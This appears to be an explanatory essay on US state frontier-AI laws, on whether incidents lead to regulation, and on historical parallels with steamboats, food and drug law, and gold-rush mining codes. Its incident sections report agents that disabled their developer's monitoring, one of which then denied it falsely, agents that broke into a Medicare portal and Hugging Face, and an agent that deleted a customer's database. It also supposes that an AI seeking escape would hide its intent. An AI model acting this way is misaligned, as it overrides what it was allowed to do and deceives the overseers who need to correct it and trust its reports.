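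The law did add new requirements. A large developer must now follow its own framework, and the state can seek a fine of up to $1 million if it doesn't. It must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, and regularly send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger.

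SB 53 also left out a ban on unsafe releases, a shutdown requirement and a board to oversee developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists further cuts that legislators made to earlier drafts of the bill to satisfy opponents. They removed audits that would have begun in 2030, reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, took away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers, and let companies keep their internal risk assessments from the public. The committee called the result "very light-touch" and noted that it sets no particular standards for what companies disclose.

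New York went through much the same process. In 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required yearly audits. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the whole text with a near copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She signed the original in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and in March 2026 she signed the rewritten version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

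Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the versions. The later version drops the ban, the audits and the special protections for employees, and cuts the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. But the sponsors won some improvements on California's law. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. They must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office, which they fund and which can write further rules. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each risk, while California's law requires it to describe only how the company "approaches" them.

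Illinois then restored the audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law uses the same template as the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and adds stronger internal channels for whistleblowers and a ban on local AI rules. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the yearly audits start on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) adds that the companies will have to publish the results.

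| Bill or law | Independent audits | Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | Yearly from 2026 | Yes | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% |
| SB 53 (2025) | None | No | $1 million |
| RAISE Act as first passed (2025) | Yearly | Yes | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act as amended (2026) | None | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
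| SB 315 (2026) | Yearly from 2028 | No | $1 million, then $3 million |

These laws may matter well beyond the three states. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), a reporter for Capitol News Illinois, and a company has little reason to write a separate framework for the rest of the country.

### Whether copying practice favours the companies

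Critics say that a law copied from company practice gives companies the law they wanted. In an interview for City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's senate, accused tech and venture capital firms of "trying to literally write their own AI safety laws for us". He still claimed victory, because the final version went further than California's law.

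The critics have a good argument, because the duties give a company that wants to avoid fines a reason to promise as little as it can, in words as vague as the regulator will accept. Suppose one developer promises a month of outside testing for every new model, and another promises "appropriate" testing. If both release a model after a week, only the first has clearly broken its framework. New York's demand for detail makes vague promises harder, but a company might still comply by describing weak precautions in detail.

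Audits don't solve this problem. Illinois's auditors will check whether companies comply with "their own standards", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) puts it, so an auditor could give a perfect report to a company whose framework allows it to release a dangerous model. Under California's SB 1047, auditors would have checked compliance with duties set by the state, including the duty to take reasonable care.

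SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. So the law would do little to stop a company from retreating from its promises to pause, as Anthropic did.

On the other hand, a company that tests its models carefully may still not want the law to require it. According to the Assembly committee, Anthropic supported SB 53, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and other business groups opposed it unless legislators amended it further. If the bill had only put what the industry wanted into law, these groups would have had little reason to fight it. Anthropic may have supported the bill because it thought the rules were good for safety, or because it wanted its competitors to pay for precautions it was already taking.

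The provisions that were cut are better evidence of what the industry cared about than those that survived. A ban on unsafe releases, or an auditor applying the state's standards, would let an outsider overrule a company's judgment about safety, and none of the three laws includes either. The remaining provisions mostly require companies to disclose their own judgments and act on them. The critics are therefore right that companies still decide how much risk is acceptable, though the laws force them to reveal more than before.

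Supporters see disclosure as a first step. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California's approach as starting with transparency to build the evidence for later regulation. The history of audit requirements gives this view some support, since Illinois adopted them even though they had failed with SB 1047 and been dropped from SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Company practice gave lawmakers a starting point but did not prevent a later legislature from requiring more.

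It is harder to show that the early practice caused any of this. Legislators may have passed whatever the companies would tolerate, and companies tend to tolerate rules that require what they already do. In that case the industry's political power shaped the laws, and the voluntary frameworks mainly showed how far the laws could go before the industry resisted.

### How an incident becomes a rule

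The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that governments make big changes when public attention, a workable proposal and favourable politics come together. A focusing event supplies the attention, and opponents of regulation find it embarrassing to block a bill until news coverage fades a few weeks or months later. Writing a good law from scratch usually takes longer than that, so legislators look for an existing proposal, even one drafted for a rather different problem.

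One AI incident followed this pattern closely. In November 2023 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone companies, opened an inquiry into the use of AI in automated calls. Two months later thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a fake version of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The commission announced 18 days later that a 1991 law restricting artificial voices in such calls also covered voices made with AI. The commission already had a law it could extend and had been studying the problem.

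Most incidents have had slower or weaker effects:

| Date | Harm | Official response | Delay | New binding rule? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | A bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' chat titles and payment details | Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data | 10 days | No, the regulator used existing privacy law |
| October 2023 | A student in Texas used AI to make fake nude images of classmates | Congress passed the Take It Down Act | 19 months | Yes, platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request |
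| January 2024 | Automated calls imitated President Biden's voice | The Federal Communications Commission extended a 1991 law to AI voices | 18 days | Yes |
| February 2024 | A 14-year-old in Florida died by suicide after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot | California passed SB 243, on companion chatbots | 20 months | Yes, operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts |
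| July 2025 | A coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database | No significant response | – | No |
| September 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude to attack about 30 organisations | A committee of the US House asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify | About 10 weeks | No |
| Mostly May and June 2026 | OpenAI's agents misbehaved in 19 cases that the company had published by mid-October | No common response to the cases as a group | – | No |
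| June 2026 | An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal | The prime minister condemned it, and the government began planning tougher rules | At least 3 months | Not by November |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | The European Commission investigated under the AI Act | Less than 5 months | No, the Act already existed |

This is a selection, and the 19 cases may overlap with incidents listed separately. A law that followed an incident might also have passed without it. Still, the three incidents that led to new rules each involved a kind of wrong that people already understood, such as sexual abuse or election fraud, and victims who were easy to sympathise with. None of the incidents in which an agent or a hacker got into computer systems has yet led to new rules.

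The most recent cases may need more time. Two of the three new rules took more than a year and a half, much longer than the time since the Medicare breach. OpenAI caused part of the delay in that case, because the government couldn't respond to a breach it didn't know about. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the breach happened in June but the government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

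State legislatures, by contrast, passed their laws on catastrophic risk without a catastrophe to prompt them. Even SB 315 had passed both houses by the end of May 2026, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records, before the Medicare breach and the attack on Hugging Face. The federal restrictions that June also came before anyone had reported serious harm from the models. So far, incidents have mostly led to rules about familiar harms to individuals, while the rules about catastrophe have come from company practice and fears about the future.

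### Incidents the new laws may miss

The two mechanisms are connected because the reporting requirements lawmakers adopt early determine which later accidents they hear about. The 2026 incidents show how much the wording of those requirements matters.

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four ways. Three require death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a minor breach like the one in Australia would not meet them even if it happened in California. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

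OpenAI described two cases on 20 October that might fit. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI would have to report these cases only if they showed that a catastrophe had become more likely, and the company would be the first to judge that. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

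SB 1047 would have been more likely to cover such cases. Its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The Assembly committee notes that legislators had narrowed several categories of incident in SB 53 to those that cause actual harm. This made reporting less of a burden, but it means the state may not learn about near misses.

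### The dispute over warning shots

Many people who would rather wait for evidence are counting on a warning shot, an incident serious enough to change minds but mild enough for society to survive. Such an incident may not come before a catastrophe, and it may not lead to good rules if it does.

One reason to expect a survivable AI accident before a catastrophe is that weaker systems come before stronger ones and make clumsier mistakes. Another is that small accidents are more common than huge ones in most technologies. As an invented example, if serious but survivable AI accidents are ten times as frequent as catastrophes, and both occur randomly at steady rates, the chance that a survivable accident comes first is 10/11, or about 91%.

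But the rates may not stay steady. If stronger models made catastrophes as frequent as survivable accidents, the chance would fall to 50%. Some catastrophes may also have no smaller version. A criminal's first successful attempt to make a contagious virus with AI could start a pandemic. An AI system that wanted to escape human control and understood its situation would have a reason to behave well until it could succeed. This is the most worrying possibility, because tests and years of good conduct would then falsely reassure people.

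People noticed agents misbehaving in the 2026 incidents, which is some evidence against the idea that misbehaving systems will always hide until it is too late. The incidents are weaker evidence about more capable systems, which might be better at avoiding detection. They also show that a developer can see warning signs long before the public does.

Optimists expect a serious, widely publicized accident to break the political deadlock and give the best existing proposals a chance. The fake Biden calls are an encouraging example, though the Federal Communications Commission only had to reinterpret a law, which is much easier than getting Congress to pass one.

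Others expect a crisis to produce bad rules. Chatham House warns that crises don't reliably produce good ones, which fits Kingdon's account, since legislators in a hurry may choose a proposal that is ready over one that would help. After a major AI cyberattack, for instance, they might demand more tests of hacking ability because the government already runs such tests, and put off dealing with biological weapons. They might also give officials sweeping secret powers that outlast the emergency.

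The most pessimistic prediction is that accidents will change little, because almost any accident can be explained in more than one way. If an agent breaks into a hospital's computers, safety researchers may blame the model, the developer may blame a careless customer, and security experts may blame the hospital. Each explanation points to a different law, and opponents of regulation can use the disagreement to delay all of them. *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* (Rao, 2026) reported in October that demands for regulation were growing but that the White House showed little interest. This gives the pessimists some support, but no agent had yet caused a disaster that voters couldn't ignore, so it doesn't show how the federal government would react to one.

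People who want rules can draft good laws now, which would be useful with or without an accident to prompt them, and they can strengthen the duty to report near misses. Neither would help much if the first serious accident were too severe to recover from.

### What the next two years could show

California's technology department must recommend by January 2027 whether the state should change which models and developers SB 53 covers. New York's new office can start writing rules that month, and Illinois's audits begin a year later. If the states then demand stronger precautions than companies already take, that will be good evidence that early norms can be a first step. If companies instead make their frameworks vaguer, the auditors approve them and no legislature responds, that will support the critics.

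A practice that companies abandon would be a better test of whether norms matter in themselves. Suppose several developers stopped letting outsiders test their models before release. If legislators then required such testing, the old practice would have influenced the law even after the industry stopped supporting it. If legislators dropped the idea, industry power would be the more likely explanation for what the laws contain.

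The strongest evidence for the optimists about warning shots would be a serious AI accident that led, within a year or so, to a binding rule aimed at its cause. An accident that killed people or did billions of dollars of damage would support the pessimists if no new rule followed within two years, or if the accident led to a rushed law that ignored the cause.

Two years without a reported accident would do little to show whether systems were safe or were failing in ways nobody had noticed. Learning that a company had concealed a serious accident, or that a model had hidden a dangerous ability during testing, would be more informative. Either discovery would make it riskier to rely on a warning shot, because the public record of accidents would be a poor guide to how close a catastrophe was.

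## How fast accidents brought rules to steamboats, food and drugs

On 9 June 1816, a boiler on the steamboat Washington burst near Marietta, Ohio, and threw scalding water over the crew. Congress did not pass a law to make steamboats safer until 1838, after 22 years of deadly accidents, and did not pass one that made much difference until 1852. American drug law also developed slowly. It had a weak start in 1906, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until a 1962 law required it. Both histories support the idea that accidents bring rules, but they also show that many accidents can happen first.

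### From the first explosion to the first law

James Watt, whose steam engines ran at low pressure, opposed high-pressure ones because he thought they were too likely to explode. Other engineers built them anyway after his patent expired in 1800. According to a paper by the computer scientist Nancy Leveson, reprinted in IEEE's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021), Watt's warnings slowed their spread in England. But high-pressure engines became standard on America's western rivers, such as the Ohio and the Mississippi.

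In 1817 Philadelphia's city council asked a panel how to make steamboats safer. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the panel recommended two safety valves on every boat, one of them locked to prevent tampering, and boiler tests much like those gunmakers used on barrels. The council sent this advice to the state legislature, which ignored it. Both ideas became federal law 35 years later.

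Alabama required inspections from 1826, and several other states followed, but their laws applied only to travel within each state. Congress had broader authority over commerce on navigable waterways, which the Supreme Court confirmed in 1824 in a case that also broke up a steamboat monopoly in New York. New companies then entered the business quickly, which led to more explosions.

That same year the Aetna exploded in New York Harbor and killed 13 people. The House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure engines but had almost no information about boilers, and the proposal failed. A ban might have been a mistake. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) notes that low-pressure boilers had injured more people than high-pressure ones up to 1832.

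In February 1830 the steamboat Helen McGregor exploded at Memphis and killed about 60 people. Congress told the Treasury secretary, Samuel Ingham, to find out how to prevent such accidents. Steamboat owners refused to help his investigators. Then Ingham read that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, was studying the problem but couldn't afford experiments. He agreed to pay for them, at an estimated cost of $1,500. This was the first time the federal government had funded private research.

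The institute's scientists built a small glass boiler and a larger iron one to test several popular theories. Some people believed that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen exploded, but the experiments showed that the water did not split. Others thought that water pumped into an overheated boiler would flash into steam and burst it. When the scientists tried this, the pressure fell, and adding more water lowered it further. Rivermen believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion. The scientists disproved this by taking a boiler to a quarry and raising the pressure gradually until it exploded.

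Congress considered a law before the results were in. A bill of 1832 would have provided federally funded inspections and stopped crews from building up steam without enough water while a boat stood still, but it failed. The rule on water addressed the cause of most explosions, according to Langlois and colleagues. The pumps that fed the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped when the boat stopped, while the fires kept burning. The water level dropped and the fire weakened the exposed metal, which is why most explosions happened at or near docks.

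*Gently Down the Stream* (2002) lists the main obstacles to regulating steamboats: owners opposed it, people disagreed about what caused explosions, and many doubted that Congress had the constitutional power to interfere with private property. The Franklin Institute's reports of 1836 and 1837 should have settled much of the disagreement about causes. They also recommended inspections, minimum standards and penalties, but Congress still did nothing.

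In January 1838 the U.S. Senate passed a steamboat bill, but the House refused to pass it. On 25 April the Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, by the count Langlois and colleagues use. The House then dropped its opposition, and the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* became law on 7 July, 73 days after the explosion.

### Why the first law failed

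The Act required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months. A federal judge appointed the inspectors, and the owner paid each of them five dollars per inspection. This fee was an inspector's only income from the work, so he had a good reason to avoid a reputation for strictness. He had to certify whether the boilers were "sound and fit for use", but the Act didn't specify how to determine this. Many inspections were careless or fraudulent. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* adds that the judges knew little about steamboats, and that people who did were often disqualified as inspectors because they had a financial interest in building the boats.

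The Act did impose strict liability rules. If a boiler burst and injured someone, the court had to presume the owner or crew negligent unless they could show otherwise. Crew members whose negligence killed someone could get ten years of hard labour. But few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages, so the threat of a lawsuit did little to deter negligence.

The Act also required crews to open the safety valve whenever a boat stopped. That kept the pressure down but did not keep water in the boiler, which the failed bill of 1832 was meant to do.

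### The Acts of 1852 and 1871

A U.S. Congress document reported 41 steamboat accidents on western waters alone in 1839 and said the new law fell far short. *A Bill to amend an act*, introduced in the House in January 1844, would have set qualifications for engineers on high-pressure boats. The country did not get such requirements until 1852.

On 28 July 1852 the Henry Clay raced another boat down the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats. The Henry Clay was lost and at least 70 people died, many of them wealthy or prominent. Congress passed a new steamboat law 33 days later. The law was so detailed, down to the diameter of pump chambers and the thickness of boiler plates, that its drafters had probably begun well before the wreck.

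This time the U.S. Congress specified what inspectors had to do. Every year they had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the level they would allow in service. For a standard new high-pressure boiler, this meant a test at 165 pounds per square inch and a working limit of 110. They could lock one safety valve away from the crew, and had to check that the boilers would get enough water even when the boat wasn't moving. Congress also required engineers and pilots to hold licences.

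Some owners supported the change. Western owners wanted the government to pay for inspections, and now it did. In return for accepting closer inspection, owners also persuaded Congress to drop the presumption of negligence, which made them somewhat harder to sue.

The new authorities still made mistakes. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes a safety guard meant to warn the crew when a boiler overheated. The guard apparently didn't work well, but the Treasury Department, despite having scientific advice, had it installed on hundreds of boats by 1855. The engineers who ran the boilers every day rightly complained that the guards were "intolerable nuisances", and their resistance ended the guards' use by the early 1860s.

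The 1852 Act had made steamboats safer, but it applied only to passenger boats and left much of the enforcement to local officials. It was still in force in April 1865, when the Sultana, with a badly patched boiler, exploded near Memphis. The boat was carrying more than 2,400 people, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. The explosion killed over 1,700 and is still the deadliest maritime disaster in American history.

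Congress took almost six years to respond, passing *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life* in February 1871. The act extended inspection to freight boats, removed local inspectors who lacked the required qualifications, and let a national board of supervising inspectors write many of the detailed rules. The board could then update those rules without waiting for Congress.

### Were steamboats getting safer anyway?

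The usual account of these years comes from the historian John Burke, who argued in 1966 that the unregulated system had failed and that mounting deaths forced a reluctant country to accept federal regulation. Langlois and colleagues tested his claim that the system had failed, using new data on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860. They combined improved lists of explosions and deaths with estimates of how far passengers and crew had travelled. Their unit is a million person-miles, or a thousand people each travelling a thousand miles.

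| Year | Explosions per million person-miles | Deaths per million person-miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1825 | 0.080 | 0.596 |
| 1830 | 0.101 | 1.151 |
| 1838 | 0.024 | 0.475 |
| 1848 | 0.011 | 0.084 |
| 1852 | 0.008 | 0.117 |
| 1853 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 1854 | 0.004 | 0.049 |
| 1860 | 0.002 | 0.040 |

The risk of an explosion on a given journey fell by about nine tenths between 1825 and 1852, before any effective federal law. But travel grew about fortyfold, so explosions rose from 4 to 16 a year. This is why Leveson says that explosions kept increasing, while Langlois and colleagues say that boats were becoming safer.

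Langlois and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much the passage of time, the average age of the boats, the number of people they carried and the 1852 Act each contributed to the yearly rates. Their estimates imply that the 1852 Act cut explosions by about 65% and deaths by about 83%, compared with what would otherwise have happened. They found no measurable effect from the 1838 Act.

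As a check, they pretended the 1852 law dated from other years. A law dated 1848 or 1850 seemed to have no effect, and one dated 1854 or 1856 seemed to have a weaker effect than the real one. So something did change around 1852, beyond the long improvement.

They also projected the earlier pattern forward to estimate what would have happened without the Act. The projected rate of explosions per mile is more than four times the actual rate for 1853, but less than twice the actual rate for 1860. Multiplying the projected rates by the distances people travelled gives about 131 explosions over those eight years, compared with the 47 that happened. If that is roughly right, the Act prevented most of the explosions that would otherwise have happened, but boats would slowly have become as safe without it.

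The size of the effect is uncertain. The fall from 0.117 deaths in 1852 to 0.004 in 1853 exaggerates it, because 1853 was an unusually lucky year. The rate was more than ten times higher in 1854, though still less than half the 1852 level. Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors*, from about 1853, complained that most boats in its district didn't yet comply and that the inspectors were too lenient. If those complaints were accurate, the Act is unlikely to explain the whole fall in 1853.

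Around 1850 boats also began to use glass gauges that clearly showed the water level in the boilers, and separate pumps that kept filling the boilers while a boat was docked. The Act required some of this equipment, but owners had started to install it earlier. Eight years of data after the Act are too few for any statistical test to separate these causes with much confidence.

The study also leaves out fires, collisions and the Hudson, so it can't show whether the Act would have saved the passengers of the Henry Clay. Death counts also vary by source. According to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*, explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the Act, while the rates in the study imply 238 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852.

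The small improvements that mechanics and boilermakers kept making explain the gain in steamboat safety better than government research does. Langlois and colleagues give both explanations, and suggest that the research may have done more for safety than regulation did. Their own evidence makes that doubtful, because only 500 separate copies of the Franklin Institute's report were in print and few people on the rivers knew about it until the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in 1849. By then the explosion rate had already fallen by more than 80%.

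Burke was wrong if he meant that the unregulated system was getting worse, but many preventable deaths still occurred under it. Supporters of light regulation can point to the long improvement without an effective federal law, while opponents can reply that a pressure test, which the Philadelphia panel had recommended in 1817, still made a large difference when it finally became compulsory.

### Food and drugs

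Food and drug law had no clear starting point like the explosion on the *Washington*, because people had always sold bad food and useless medicine. Congress began looking into the purity of drugs in the 1840s, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's *The Pure Food and Drug Act*. Harvey Wiley, a government chemist, recalled in *The History of a Crime Against the Food Law* that his bureau began its fight for a food and drug bill in 1883, which took 23 years to succeed.

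Wiley helped build public support by feeding preservatives such as formaldehyde to volunteers. Then in 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants, and Congress passed two laws within months. One of them, the Meat Inspection Act, put federal inspectors in the plants. The big meatpackers had opposed inspection, but after the scandal they wanted it in order to restore customers' trust, as long as taxpayers paid, which was much the same as what the western steamboat owners had wanted earlier.

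The other law, the Federal Food and Drugs Act of 1906, banned adulterated and misbranded products from interstate trade. It didn't cover cosmetics or medical devices, and companies didn't have to test a drug before selling it. Officials had to find a dangerous product on the market and then prove their case. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the law banned false statements about what a medicine contained but not about what it could cure. A company could sell a worthless medicine as a cancer cure if it labelled the ingredients correctly.

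Enforcement could be weak even when a seller clearly broke the law. In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, Javorsky gives the example of Clark Stanley, who sold "snake oil" at the Chicago World's Fair in 1893. Government chemists tested it in 1916 and found that it was mostly mineral oil, and Stanley paid a $20 fine.

By 1933 a bill to replace the 1906 law was before Congress, but it threatened advertising revenue and President Franklin Roosevelt gave it little priority. In 1937 a company sold an antibiotic called Elixir Sulfanilamide without testing whether it was poisonous. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Congress then added a safety review for new drugs to the bill, and the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) became law the following June. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could now review the safety of new drugs before companies sold them,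 and the law also covered cosmetics and devices. But companies still didn't have to prove that a drug worked.

That gap lasted until 1962. Thalidomide, a sleeping pill that doctors also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, went on sale in Germany in 1957. When a company applied to sell it in the United States in 1960, Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve it because the company hadn't shown it was safe. The company kept pressing her to approve it. In 1961 reports arrived from Europe of babies born without arms or legs. Thalidomide eventually harmed at least 10,000 children.

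Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill in Congress, though much of it dealt with high prices. It lacked support until the thalidomide disaster. The law that passed in 1962 required companies to prove through well-controlled studies that their drugs worked, to report harmful side effects, and to get the informed consent of people in drug trials.

The main new requirement, that drugs be proven effective, had little to do with the disaster. Thalidomide was dangerous, and the 1938 law had already let Kelsey stop it for that reason. Congress used the alarm over safety to pass an effectiveness rule that reformers wanted anyway. It may have been a good rule, but it shows that a disaster can lead to a law that doesn't address what caused it.

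The 1962 law also didn't require a new drug to be better than existing ones. Javorsky, who works at the Future of Life Institute and wants a similar agency for AI, admits that companies often find it safer to develop near-copies of existing drugs. She notes that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010. Regulation can't be the whole cause, because the period begins 12 years before the 1962 law, but she thinks regulators' growing fear of risk is an important cause.

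### What it took to get a law that worked

Congress looks slow if the count starts with the first deaths, and fast if it starts with the last disaster before each law.

| Law | Event before it | Time from event to law | Earlier effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steamboat Act of 1838 | Moselle explosion | 73 days | Failed bill of 1832 |
| Steamboat Act of 1852 | Henry Clay wreck | 33 days | House bill of 1844 |
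| Food and drug laws of 1906 | *The Jungle* | A few months | Campaign since 1883 |
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 | Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths | Less than a year | Bill of 1933 |
| Drug amendments of 1962 | Thalidomide birth defects | About a year | Kefauver's bill of 1961 |

In every row, somebody had been working on a law before the disaster, which fits Kingdon's account. But a draft can go unpassed for decades, and most accidents didn't prompt lawmakers to return to one. About 230 American steamboats exploded in the three decades after the Washington exploded, and Congress responded seriously to only a handful.

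The number of deaths doesn't explain which steamboat accidents Congress responded to. The Aetna accident killed 13 people in New York Harbor and the House discussed a ban, while the Teche accident killed 60 the next year and Congress did nothing. A new law passed a month after the Henry Clay disaster, which killed prominent people. The Sultana disaster killed more than twenty times as many, most of them soldiers, but a new law took years. An AI accident in a capital city might therefore do more to bring about regulation than a much worse one elsewhere.

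The early laws were weak partly because owners and manufacturers opposed stronger ones, and partly because legislators left out the hard details. Steamboat inspectors in 1838, for example, had no standard to apply. Illinois's AI auditors will apply standards that each company writes for itself.

The authorities needed to know why boilers burst, but they learned little about this from accidents. After 14 years of explosions, many engineers still believed theories that the Franklin Institute later disproved by experiment. This weakens the argument that governments should wait to learn from harm what to regulate, because the explosions made the danger clear but somebody had to pay for research to find the causes.

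They also had to learn how to run an inspection system: who should choose the inspectors, who should pay them and who should check their work. They probably couldn't have learned this by waiting. The 1838 Act saved few lives, if any, but its failure showed Congress what to change. A bad early law can also survive for decades, as Britain's Red Flag Acts did, so a weak first law is useful only if legislators revisit it.

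### The boilers that stayed unregulated

Steamboats and drugs are a biased sample, because people study them as examples of regulation. If half of all dangerous technologies got effective rules after about 35 years and the other half never did, a history of famous safety laws would include only the first half, and its readers would wrongly conclude that accidents always bring rules in the end.

Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, examines factory boilers, a case that such a history would leave out. These boilers killed at least 209 people in Britain in the 1840s, 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. Better records and the spread of steam power explain some of the increase, but deaths grew faster than the engines' total horsepower. Between 1863 and 1868, more people died in boiler explosions than as passengers on the country's railways.

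Britain regulated boilers on passenger ships and trains but never set up regular government inspection of factory boilers. Until the 1880s, only a coroner's inquest could investigate an explosion, and only if someone had died. The victims were mostly working class, and the jurors, who seldom understood boilers, almost always called the deaths accidents.

Rules for factory boilers in the United States also came much later than rules for steamboats. Design World describes how an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905 and led to state boiler rules in 1908. Congress had passed its first law on steamboat boilers 70 years earlier.

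The selection can also work the other way. Some new technologies frighten people but never do much harm or get special rules, so historians of safety law have little reason to write about them. Leaving them out makes unregulated technology look more dangerous than it usually is.

Both biases make the 22 or 36 years from the western rivers a poor forecast for AI. The history of the British factories suggests that some AI harms could stay unregulated even if others quickly lead to new laws. Fraud and bad medical advice, for example, mostly hurt people one at a time, and a law passed after a spectacular AI accident might do nothing for the victims of either.

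## How unregulated periods ended without a disaster, or did not end

Effective laws on steamboats and medicines came only after many deaths. Some other industries got rules without a disaster, usually because people inside the industry wanted them. California's gold miners wrote their own rules within about two years of the first strike. Radio stations and aircraft companies asked Congress for a federal law, and geneticists suspended some of their own experiments before anything had gone wrong. In 1996 Congress instead protected internet platforms from many lawsuits, and that protection has lasted three decades.

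### Gold miners

When James Marshall found gold in California on 24 January 1848, the US government had no working system for controlling mines on public land. It had once leased out lead mines in the Midwest for a 10% royalty, but by the 1830s many smelters had stopped paying and the government couldn't control its own agents, according to *Gold Rush Legacy* (Clay and Wright, 2012). In February 1848 the American military commander in California, who apparently hadn't heard about the gold, abolished Mexican mining law. Congress later considered licences, auctions and leases, but it had little prospect of enforcing them 3,000 miles away and passed no mining law until 1866.

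At first miners dug wherever they could find room. By 1849 it was their custom to leave tools in a hole to show they were coming back. Then they held meetings and wrote codes for each district. All 52 of the 1850–1852 codes that Clay and Wright studied set the size of a claim, and 42 required the miner to keep working it. *Gold Rushes Are All the Same* (McDowell 2012) explains that under many codes, a miner who stopped for three or five days could lose the claim to anyone who didn't already have one, so "claim jumping" was often legal.

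These rules suited people racing to find a few rich deposits. Newcomers could vote at the meetings and had no reason to support a code that let the first arrivals keep everything. But the rules didn't make property very secure. *Order Without Law*, an earlier paper by Clay and Wright, finds that the codes dealt as much with the rights of claim jumpers as with those of claim holders, which led to constant litigation.

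The best-known defence of the mining camps is *The Not So Wild, Wild West*, a Mises Daily reprint of a 1979 paper by the economists Terry Anderson and P. J. Hill. They argue that private groups in the West protected property and kept order with little help from government. Miners' courts chose a judge and jury from the crowd, and a miner who lost could ask a mass meeting to reverse the verdict. In Colorado, several court systems competed for cases. Anderson and Hill think this worked because people had much to lose by fighting, and because most settlers arrived with the same ideas about who owned what.

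They also say that the West was less violent than its reputation, citing a count of only 45 killings in five Kansas cattle towns between 1870 and 1885. But these towns were so small that even a few killings meant a high homicide rate. Roth's *Homicide Rates in the American West* gives Dodge City a rate of at least 165 per 100,000 adults a year, which is equivalent to 1.65 killings a year in a town of 1,000 adults. In most of the rest of the United States, the yearly rate was 10 per 100,000 or less. An adult who lived in Dodge City from 1876 to 1885 had at least a 1 in 61 chance of being murdered.

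Another of Anderson and Hill's figures looks wrong. They repeat a claim that San Francisco had more than a hundred murders in the six months before vigilantes organised in 1856, and only two in the next three months. Roth's minimum for the city works out at about 31 killings per 100,000 adults a year, which would be roughly 15 a year even if all of its 50,000 or so people were adults.

Roth's figures refute the idea that the West was peaceful, but they don't show that a lack of government caused the killing. The cattle towns had marshals, and San Francisco had a professional police force. *The Gold Rush and Afterwards*, a study of the city's homicides, finds that disputes between unrelated people, some over mining claims, account for most of the increase during the gold rush. Because other kinds of murder didn't rise in the same way, it concludes that weak social control was not the cause.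 McDowell finds almost no fighting over claims among Americans in the diggings. So the narrower argument that miners could settle who owned a small patch of ground without a state still holds.

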